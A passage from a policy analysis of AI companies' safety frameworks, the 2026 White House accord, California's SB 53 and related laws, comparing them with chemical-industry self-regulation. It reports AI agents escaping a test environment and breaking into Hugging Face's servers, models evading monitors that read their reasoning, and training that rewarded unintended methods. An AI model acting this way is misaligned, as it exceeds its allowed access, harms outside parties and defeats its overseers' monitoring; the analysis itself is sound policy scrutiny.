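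The rewrite also seems to conflict with the commitment Anthropic signed in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the model's risks below its thresholds. Anthropic could answer that the same text lets companies change their approach if they explain why, and that it did explain. If that is right, the Seoul promise was weaker than it looked in 2024.

A company can make a promise harder to rewrite without making it permanent. It could give a year's notice before weakening a rule, or keep the old rule for any model already in training. Either would stop it from dropping a rule just as a model was about to break it. It could also promise to pause if every rival with a comparable model made the same promise. That would answer Kaplan's objection, but each company might wait for the others to promise first.

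### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of six AI companies signed new voluntary promises. Models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently reached beyond their test environments, in some cases into other organisations' systems.

Reports give two names to the agreement, a single page of text that Trump posted online with a page of signatures. The signed document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as does Basu. The first is probably the document's title and the second the administration's name for the agreement. Singh (2026), in *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives*,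 describes a document that the administration "cast as an accord", and on the same day Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

The chief executives of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Nvidia (Jensen Huang), Google (Sundar Pichai) and Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) signed, as did Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI. Some reports list SpaceX instead of xAI because xAI is now part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Amazon and Microsoft signed the White House commitments in 2023 but did not sign this accord.

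Each company agreed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during training and after deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should ensure that models don't hack into systems or access them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
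3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. They accepted that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time", but committed to them whether or not that happens.

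The accord improves on the promises of 2023 by also applying controls during training, whereas the earlier commitment to publish reports covered only public releases. But none of the accord's four layers requires a company to publish anything. The auditor reports to the board, so a company could follow the accord completely and still release a model without publishing a safety report.

The phrase "as intended" is another weakness. Suppose one company designs its filters to stop 99% of dangerous requests and another designs its filters to stop 60%. If both perform as designed, an auditor could truthfully report that both companies' controls work as intended. Tom Wheeler of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, objects that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight (Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*). Gallagher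 had similarly argued before the accord existed that audits don't solve the problem if the standards behind them are hollow.

The accord states no penalty for a company that ignores it. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Safety advocates answered that morally binding does not mean enforceable, according to The News International. A constitution is usually backed by courts that can overrule the people it binds, but the accord has nothing similar. Trump suggested that a board of about ten people might oversee the companies. He also argued that outsiders would struggle to inspect such complex models. That difficulty is real, but it is also a reason to doubt that the companies' word is enough.

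Supporters see more value in the agreement. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Zuckerberg called the agreement a start and said the companies would do more. Huang argued that safety and innovation don't conflict, because companies will develop technology for both. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks the agreement is in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but that it leaves questions unanswered (Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*).

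The fourth layer may be the most useful. Once an auditor has warned a board committee in writing, its members can't later say they didn't know. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors who knowingly ignore serious warnings. Such lawsuits are hard to win and protect shareholders more than the public, but directors dislike them. So even a promise with no penalty of its own could create some legal risk for the people who break it.

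Critics want that risk to be much greater. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies can reduce the danger, since the public suffers the consequences of unsafe decisions. Amodei, who signed the accord, did not treat the matter as settled, as Sacks did. He said that "the mechanism, how we address those risks is still under discussion".

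### The deadlines agreed in December

The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed on some on 3 December 2026, when they met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The news site Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), still called the accord "nonbinding". *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company has now promised.

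| Deadline | What each company has to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Make public a roadmap, with dates, for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of the board meet and check compliance |

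These dates make the accord more credible, because a missed deadline is easier to see than a breach of a vague promise to be careful. The White House also published the dates, so the companies can't quietly agree to drop them. The companies still face no stated penalty for being late.

A company can also meet a deadline while doing very little. xAI published a draft of its framework in February 2025, when the Seoul deadline fell, but Gallagher writes that it consisted largely of placeholders and that a more complete version took another six months. A company could similarly hire an auditor on 31 December and give it nothing to examine until the summer, because the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The accord also doesn't define who counts as independent. The promise about the board committee is weaker still, because a company only has to "aim" to hold a meeting and can miss the date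 while claiming to have kept its word.

Outsiders should be able to check the roadmaps in January, because the companies have promised to announce them. They will learn what the internal standards contain and what the auditors and boards conclude only if the companies decide to publish that too.

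## What changes when the law requires companies to follow their own rules

The White House accord has no penalty, but the largest developers already face one in California. Since January 2026 they have had to publish a safety framework and obey it, and the state can fine them if they don't. But "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the EU's code of practice works in much the same way.

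### What California requires

California's law applies in full to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Under the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), such a company has to:

- publish a safety framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year;
- publish a report on each new frontier model no later than the day it deploys the model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators;
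- send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months;
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury;
- make no materially false or misleading statement about whether it follows its framework.

A smaller company that trains a model of this size has to publish only basic facts, such as the release date and the intended uses.

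One reason the legislature gave for the law was that some developers' reports were not "consistent and sufficient". But the law requires only summaries and lets companies remove material to protect trade secrets or public safety if they describe what they removed and why, so a six-page model card could probably comply.

The duty to report incidents is also narrow. A loss of control must be reported if it kills or injures someone, or if it causes catastrophic harm, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count too, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. The break-in at Hugging Face apparently injured nobody, so OpenAI could argue that SB 53 didn't require it to report the incident.

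The law does not require audits. A company must describe its approach to using outside evaluators, but that approach could be to use them seldom. Earlier proposals in California would have required third-party audits, according to the law firm Steptoe. Anthropic supported SB 53, while two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

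SB 53 gives extra protection to employees who manage the risk of critical incidents. A company may not punish them for telling the attorney general that it has broken the law or created a catastrophic danger. Other staff have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The new protection could matter more than the reports, because employees are often the only people who know that a company skipped a test.

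### The old excuses under the new law

SB 53 settles some of the disputes over late and missing reports. It makes no exception for previews, and it counts a model as deployed when a company makes it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. If Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro today and published the model card three weeks later, it would probably be breaking the law, provided the model was large enough for the law to cover it.

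The rule may even apply to delays that seem harmless, such as the short one between Google's first release of Gemini 4 Argon to cybersecurity partners and its safety report on the model. Unless Google published the required summaries elsewhere on time, it would have to show that the partners received the model mainly to evaluate it. Gemini 4 Carbon is a simpler case because paying customers can use it. If Carbon is a new frontier model under the law, Google had to publish a report on it by the day of release.

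A company also can't avoid reporting on the grounds that its rivals have better models. The threshold stays at 10^26 calculations however far the frontier moves, and the total includes later fine-tuning. But companies often keep their training figures secret, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether a model like GPT-4.1 is covered.

The law does not fully solve the problem of companies relying on an earlier model's report for an updated model. A company must issue a new report when it has "substantially modified" a model, but it explains in its own framework how it decides whether a change is substantial. Google could still argue that an update like the one to Deep Think was too small to require a new report.

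### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also covers developers with revenue above $500 million and requires them to publish safety frameworks, but it gives them only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor could find a missing test that a company left out of its public report, but the audits will be less useful if the company's framework never required the test.

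Companies can choose whether to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, but they must comply with the EU AI Act, whose duties have applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Signing the Code is one way to show that they comply. Signatories send a report on each of their most capable models to the European Commission's AI Office, usually by the time they release it. They must make a first report of a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. They must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that breach the Act's duties on these models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

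The code also requires more of the framework itself. Signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework, which the code defines as one that "goes beyond best practice" (quoted in METR, 2025). A mediocre framework can comply with California's law, but a European regulator could object to it for being mediocre.

### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

The main test of the California law so far concerns OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026. It is separate from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and exists to meet legal duties in California and the EU. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI defines three tiers of risk for each except manipulation.

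The tiers for loss of control describe how capable a model is and how well it can hide its actions. A Tier 1 model can finish complex tasks but falls short of human experts, and it deceives people only in narrow tests that push it to do so. A Tier 2 model does long, complex work about as well as an expert and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. A Tier 3 model is better than the best experts at most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is escaping human control.

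In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times, by releasing a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without assigning any of them a tier. None of the three system cards mentions the tiers, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It added that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices fit particular regulations.

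That answer works better for some risks than for others. OpenAI couldn't have assigned a tier for manipulation, because it hasn't defined any. On cyberattacks, it rated Astra Critical under the Preparedness Framework. Its description of that level is very close to its description of Tier 3 in the newer document, so readers of the system card lose little by not seeing the words "Tier 3". The same is largely true of biological and chemical weapons, which both frameworks cover.

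For loss of control, however, a reader can't work out the missing tier from another rating because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess that risk. OpenAI did publish some of the evidence in its safety overview of Astra. It reported that models of this class could evade the monitors that read their reasoning, mostly in tests where they had been told to try. It also found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. The first finding resembles part of the Tier 2 description, but that tier requires a model to evade detection reliably and across several methods. OpenAI was best placed to judge whether Astra does this, but it didn't publish an answer.

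OpenAI's best legal defence is probably that its framework only commits it to estimating risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". OpenAI also calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory there, so it could argue that assigning one to Astra was not yet practicable.

But OpenAI also writes in the framework that it reviews the tiers for each category when it decides whether to accept the remaining risk. If it did this for Astra, SB 53 required it to publish a summary of the assessment and the results. If it didn't, it has to explain how it followed its own framework. OpenAI also can't treat the document as mere commentary on the Preparedness Framework, because it writes there that "this FGF is our Frontier AI Framework" under California's law. The Midas Project's complaint therefore seems strong on loss of control, but for the other categories it seems to be mostly about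 labels.

The practical effect of a tier is less clear. Forlini reports that OpenAI has committed to different safeguards for each tier, but in the framework's section on safety mitigations, OpenAI says only that it tailors its measures to the model's capability and deployment. The public would learn from a published tier how dangerous OpenAI thinks a model is, but not necessarily which safeguards OpenAI must apply.

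### The attorney general's lawsuit

Only California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can seek fines under SB 53. In August 2026 he announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and at the end of September he served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He also said his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

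Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company misled and endangered the public by developing and testing models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The suit is mainly about the break-in, and its introduction doesn't mention the missing tiers.

The title page of California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. Bonta could still bring SB 53 into the case, because the unfair-competition law covers business practices that other laws forbid. The older laws also let him seek more than fines, which are the only remedy SB 53 provides when a company breaks its framework. A court that finds a public nuisance can order the company to stop it. For OpenAI, an order to change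 how it tests its models could cost far more than a fine.

The state's case against OpenAI is based partly on the company's own promises, alleging that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight while it was failing to follow its internal policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by handing over little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

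No court has tested these allegations yet. OpenAI responded that it has improved safety since the summer (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). That may well be true, but it doesn't address the claim that the company's earlier statements were misleading.

### Why companies write thinner rules

Once a company can be punished for breaking its own rules, it has a reason to write rules that are hard to break. Suppose it could promise in its framework either that twenty biologists will test every new model for a month or that it will consult experts as appropriate. If it later uses twelve biologists for two weeks, it has broken the first promise but kept the second. Its lawyers will prefer the second even if everyone at the company intends to use twenty biologists.

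SB 53 does little to prevent this. It requires a framework to cover ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, cybersecurity and internal use, but the company only has to describe how it "approaches" each one.

Critics most often cite Anthropic's response to the law. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it, instead of submitting its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher describes the new document as much thinner, with risk tiers that have no binding safeguards attached. The law therefore holds Anthropic only to vague commitments, while its detailed ones remain voluntary. Gallagher thinks that if the most safety-conscious company responds to the law by minimising its commitments, the others will follow.

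Anthropic defends having two documents by saying that they have different purposes. It says the Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what it believes best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law. OpenAI gives a similar reason for keeping two frameworks. It wants the Preparedness Framework to advance the science of managing severe risks and to change as its practices change, and it says the framework can use different definitions from those in the law.

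There is a reasonable argument for keeping a separate voluntary policy, which lets companies aim higher than they can guarantee. A company that tries an ambitious new safeguard may find after three months that it doesn't work. If the safeguard were in the legal document, the company would have to publish a formal justification within 30 days of dropping it, and could be fined for failing at it in the meantime. Some companies would respond by not trying such safeguards.

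But it doesn't explain why the legal document has to contain so little. Anthropic could have moved the commitments it was already confident of keeping into the binding framework and left the experimental ones outside. If it has followed a rule for two years without trouble, making that rule enforceable should add very little burden.

The split also limited what SB 53 could do in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The law had been in force for several weeks, but the document it covered did not include the promise. SB 53 requires companies to follow their current rules, but it lets them weaken those rules if they publish the change and their reasons. Anthropic published both, so it could have lawfully dropped the promise even if the document had included it.

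OpenAI's second framework also followed an accusation. In February 2026 the Midas Project claimed that the disputed release of GPT-5.3-Codex also broke SB 53. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the model had completed its full testing process and had not shown long-range autonomy. Three months later OpenAI published the second framework as a separate document for legal purposes. It may have wanted to reduce its exposure to such claims, and it may have been preparing for August, when EU fines became possible.

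Even the thin documents have some value. The Midas Project could make a specific complaint about loss of control only because OpenAI had written the tiers down. OpenAI's framework also serves as the public summary of the one it needs under the EU code, so there may be a fuller, unpublished version that European officials can read.

### How large the fine is

SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The table compares that maximum with the revenue of the smallest company the law fully covers and with Anthropic's revenue, which was reportedly nearing $20 billion a year in spring 2026, according to Gallagher. Daily revenue is annual revenue divided by 365.

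| | Revenue per year | Revenue per day | Time to earn $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest company fully covered | $500 million | $1.37 million | 17.5 hours |
| Anthropic, spring 2026 | $20 billion | $54.8 million | 26 minutes |

Anthropic has probably grown since then, which would make the fine smaller still by comparison.

Several violations would cost more, but the law doesn't explain how to count them. If each missing tier were a separate violation, three releases that each lacked tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control would add up to nine violations and a maximum penalty of $9 million. That is about four hours of revenue for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue. A European fine of 3% of that revenue would be $600 million, or about 11 days' worth.

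In the earlier example, a company gains $14 million by skipping a month of tests. A $1 million fine would not change that decision even if the company were certain to be caught, so the fine alone is a weak deterrent for a large developer. A finding that the company broke the law could still hurt it, because business customers may ask about it, investors will want to know before they buy shares, and private plaintiffs can use it in their own lawsuits. The resulting losses are hard to estimate but likely to exceed the fine.

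### Who should write the rules

The policy analyst Dean Ball sees SB 53's lack of detail as arguably a strength. According to Gallagher, Ball thinks the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that technologists should lead instead. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

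Recent history strongly supports this argument. If a legislature had required a particular virology quiz in 2023, companies might still be running it today, long after every leading model could pass. They would be spending time on an uninformative test and could cite it as proof of compliance. Even the companies keep having to rewrite their own thresholds, as Anthropic did with biological weapons in 2026. SB 53 contains one fixed technical number, the 10^26 calculations, and the legislature was worried enough about it to order a yearly review of the definition.

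Gallagher accepts that policymakers probably shouldn't write the technical standards, but she objects to leaving them to the companies. Her model is accounting. In the United States, a nonprofit with technical expertise, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the accounting rules that auditors check companies against, and a federal regulator oversees the board. She also cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, under which the government would decide what outcomes it wants and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them.

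A standards board could replace an outdated test much faster than a legislature could, which answers much of Ball's objection. But researchers still disagree about how to measure whether a model is deceptive, whereas accountants have had centuries to agree on what a profit is. Most of the people who know enough to write the standards work for the companies or hope to. Competing private regulators might also win business by being lenient.

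Some minimum rules would stay useful, though, because they don't depend on the technology. A law could require every framework to set at least one measurable threshold for each major risk and to name the safeguard that applies when a model crosses it. It could also require companies to give several months' notice before weakening a rule. Companies would still choose their own thresholds, so the law wouldn't need rewriting whenever a new model came out, but they could no longer satisfy it with vague wording such as "as appropriate".

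Some of the companies now want stricter laws. In August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI called for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Fortune (2026) that the extra costs could become a "moat" that protects OpenAI from newer competitors. This is a fair worry if the state extends the new duties to small companies, but less so while the strictest duties start at $500 million in revenue.

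Amodei goes further and proposes that legislation include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and measures to pace frontier development. He presents Anthropic's recent voluntary steps as a first move toward this. Anthropic could show it is serious by putting more of its existing commitments into the framework that California can already enforce.

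### Federal bills

SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so Congress could change the rules in every state. According to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, in June 2026. By early December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), there were three major proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

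Of three proposals that Congress has not passed, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would change releases the most. A company would need approval before releasing an advanced model and would no longer be the only judge of whether it had followed its own rules. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for harm to third parties from their models' unintended actions, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so companies would keep more control over what their frameworks say.

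## Does keeping the promises make AI safer?

California can now fine a company for breaking its own safety framework, but a company that follows its framework perfectly could still build dangerous models. A promise lowers risk only if it makes a company do something it wouldn't have done otherwise, and that change makes an accident or attack less likely. Compliance scores mostly record what companies have published, so they can't show whether either condition is met.

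A kept promise could lower risk in four ways:

- the company tests a model, finds a danger and fixes it;
- the model reaches a threshold, so the company has to add a safeguard;
- the company publishes its results, and outsiders spot a mistake;
- rivals copy the practice.

### Releases that companies changed or delayed

Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale because tests revealed the model's hacking abilities. It had promised to run tests of that kind, so the promise may deserve some credit for the discovery, but it deserves less for the decision to withhold the model, which Anthropic's framework did not require.

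GPT-6 Astra is the best example of a threshold at work, though OpenAI might have paused even without a framework. It paused work on the model in August 2026, when it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was delaying Astra while it re-evaluated its safety practices.

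OpenAI had had no such incident when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February without the safeguards that critics thought its framework required. The two cases involve different thresholds, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a company is more likely to act on a threshold when it already has a reason to worry.

Anthropic has also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improve. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that this delayed some launches. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, lists the pause among Anthropic's voluntary practices. No law required it, then, but Anthropic's own framework may have.

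Releases that changed because an outsider read a safety report are harder to find. Critics used published documents to challenge GPT-5.3-Codex and Grok Code Fast 1, but there is no sign that either company withdrew its model. One safety practice may be spreading to rivals. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI has promised to follow. It is too early to know whether these evaluators will change any releases.

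Counting delayed releases probably understates the effect of promises. A company that knows it will have to test in June whether its model can help build weapons can hire biologists in March and build filters in May. The model then comes out on time, and nobody outside the company sees that the promise made a difference. A written rule also gives employees something to cite when they want more time. Both effects are plausible but very hard to measure from outside.

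### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Some of its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) got out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They reached 41 of its servers, accessed some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Sabin's account of OpenAI's technical report. They also got into other outside systems and OpenAI's own. OpenAI says the agents were trying to complete the evaluation.

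Two models took part, but the main one was a research model that OpenAI used only internally. OpenAI hadn't released it, so no safety report was due. Publishing a full report on the first day of every release would not have made Hugging Face any safer.

The agents were also taking the kind of test that AI companies had promised to run. Testing for dangerous abilities can therefore be hazardous itself, though that is no reason to stop.

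OpenAI's staff had found a danger and had enough information to step in earlier, but they didn't fix it. Around late May, an internal team saw agents going online when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. OpenAI now concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

A promise to stop unsafe tests would have been more useful here than a promise to publish safety reports. OpenAI could have committed to halting any test in which an agent escaped its environment, and to restarting only once somebody had explained how it escaped. This rule would waste some time on false alarms, but it would leave less to the judgement of whoever was on call.

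The main commitments cover *internal deployment* and development unevenly.

| Commitment | What it covers before release |
|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | Red-teaming and the security of unreleased model weights, but no duty to publish |
| Seoul, May 2024 | A promise not to develop a model if the company can't keep its risks below the company's own thresholds |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Safeguards during development, for Critical models |
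| California's SB 53 | A confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Controls during training, which should keep models from hacking into systems |

None of these did much to prevent the break-in. At the time, OpenAI hadn't rated any model Critical, and the accord didn't exist. California might have learned about the risk from a quarterly summary, but that wouldn't have stopped a test that was already running.

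Supporters of voluntary disclosure can point out that OpenAI afterwards published embarrassing findings, including evidence that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting results by unintended methods. Other developers can now check their own training for the same fault. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. OpenAI's disclosure may have prompted them to look, though they also had an interest in coming forward before someone else found out.

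### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, when a model learns from a huge amount of data. Anthropic wants the time to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human values and intentions. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards.

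No earlier promise seems to have caused the delay. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic had "recently decided" to require a higher standard than it had at the time. The company had dropped its commitment to pause nine months earlier, so one of its most costly known acts of restraint came after it gave up the promise. This suggests that a company's leaders can matter more than its written rules, but then the public depends on those leaders not changing their minds.

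The six-week delay may have little effect on how soon dangerous AI arrives. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group says in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that this is probably a slight underestimate. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's staff can continue their research during the delay, using the models they already have to develop better methods.

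Another of Anthropic's new rules may do more. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research on improving future models. Lifland expects that if this rule stayed in place while AI progress sped up, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

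Amodei has argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals wouldn't provide that much time. Häggström (2026) is much harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, comparing Anthropic's offer to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

But these estimates come from a model of future AI progress that nobody can check yet, and they measure only time. Anthropic says it wants the six weeks mainly for security and alignment. If the extra work stops somebody from stealing the model's weights, the delay will have been worthwhile even if it doesn't slow AI progress. The delay should therefore be judged by how much Anthropic has improved its security and alignment by January.

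One commenter on StanislavKrym's post questioned whether the delay was real, wondering if Anthropic had finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause.

The best objection to the low estimate is that it covers only what Anthropic does alone. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and he hopes rivals will follow, an idea he calls a "race to the top". He also wants a law requiring every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of that research by about two months, and he values Anthropic's 14-day version partly as practice. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Other factors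 may have contributed, but after that rise a rival would struggle to argue that investors are certain to punish a short delay.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that the example justifies Anthropic's speeding up the race, because he considers the company's standards "woefully inadequate". He also suspects that some job candidates praise a safety practice to fit in at Anthropic, which could mislead rivals about how much the practice matters in hiring. It is too early to tell whether any rival will copy the delay.

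### How a kept promise could do nothing, or do harm

A company can keep its promises without making the public safer. It might promise only what it already does, or set itself a lenient test, as xAI did with its limit on how often its models can lie.

A promise can also do harm if a government relies on it too much and puts off regulation. The September accord, for example, makes it easier for the Trump administration to defend its preference for voluntary cooperation. But SB 53 builds on frameworks that several companies had already written voluntarily, and without them California's legislators would have had much less to work from.

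Finally, promises can restrain only the companies that take them seriously, so extra testing by one company helps only if it doesn't lose too many users to a more dangerous product. Suppose two companies have 50 million users each. The careful company's model leads to one serious case of misuse a year for every 10 million users, and the careless company's model leads to four, for a total of 25 cases a year. The careful company then adds tests that halve its rate but delay its next model, and 10 million of its users switch to its rival. It now causes two cases a year and its rival causes 24, so the total rises to 26. If only 5 million users had switched, the total would have fallen to about 24.

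AI companies haven't been making these promises long enough to show which effects are largest, but the chemical and nuclear industries have run similar schemes for decades.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Five years later, the industry's main American trade association created a programme called Responsible Care, which all its members had to join. They adopted more than 100 management practices, covering pollution, plant safety and dealings with local residents. Each company set its own targets and sent the association a yearly self-assessment of its progress, signed by the chief executive. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but hadn't done so by 2000.

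AI companies have much the same freedom under their safety frameworks.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with non-members, using data on 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They took the toxic emissions that American plants have to report to the government, weighted each chemical by how poisonous it is, and compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect for its size and type of product.

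Dirtier firms were more likely to join the programme, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, largely because this method estimates the effect of membership only from firms that joined or left during the period. Their study is fairly good evidence that the programme didn't speed up members' progress, but only weak evidence that it slowed them down.

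The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over those years. Responsible Care members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while non-members began improving faster, perhaps because they came under more public pressure. Members' pollution still fell, so anyone who looked only at them might have credited the programme. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports a 6% cut in hazardous air pollutants since 2017, but again, only a comparison with non-members could show whether the programme helped.

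Later researchers dealt better with the problem that firms choose whether to join, by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. In an early version of their paper, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger give the example of Dow Chemical, which might join because of political pressure over a plant in New Jersey. That pressure wouldn't directly change pollution at Dow's plant in Louisiana, so researchers can use it to separate the effect of membership from differences between firms that join and firms that don't.

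Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) used this method in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* to study 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. The paper's early version found a smaller increase, and only in some of its analyses, so the exact figure is uncertain. Neither version found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

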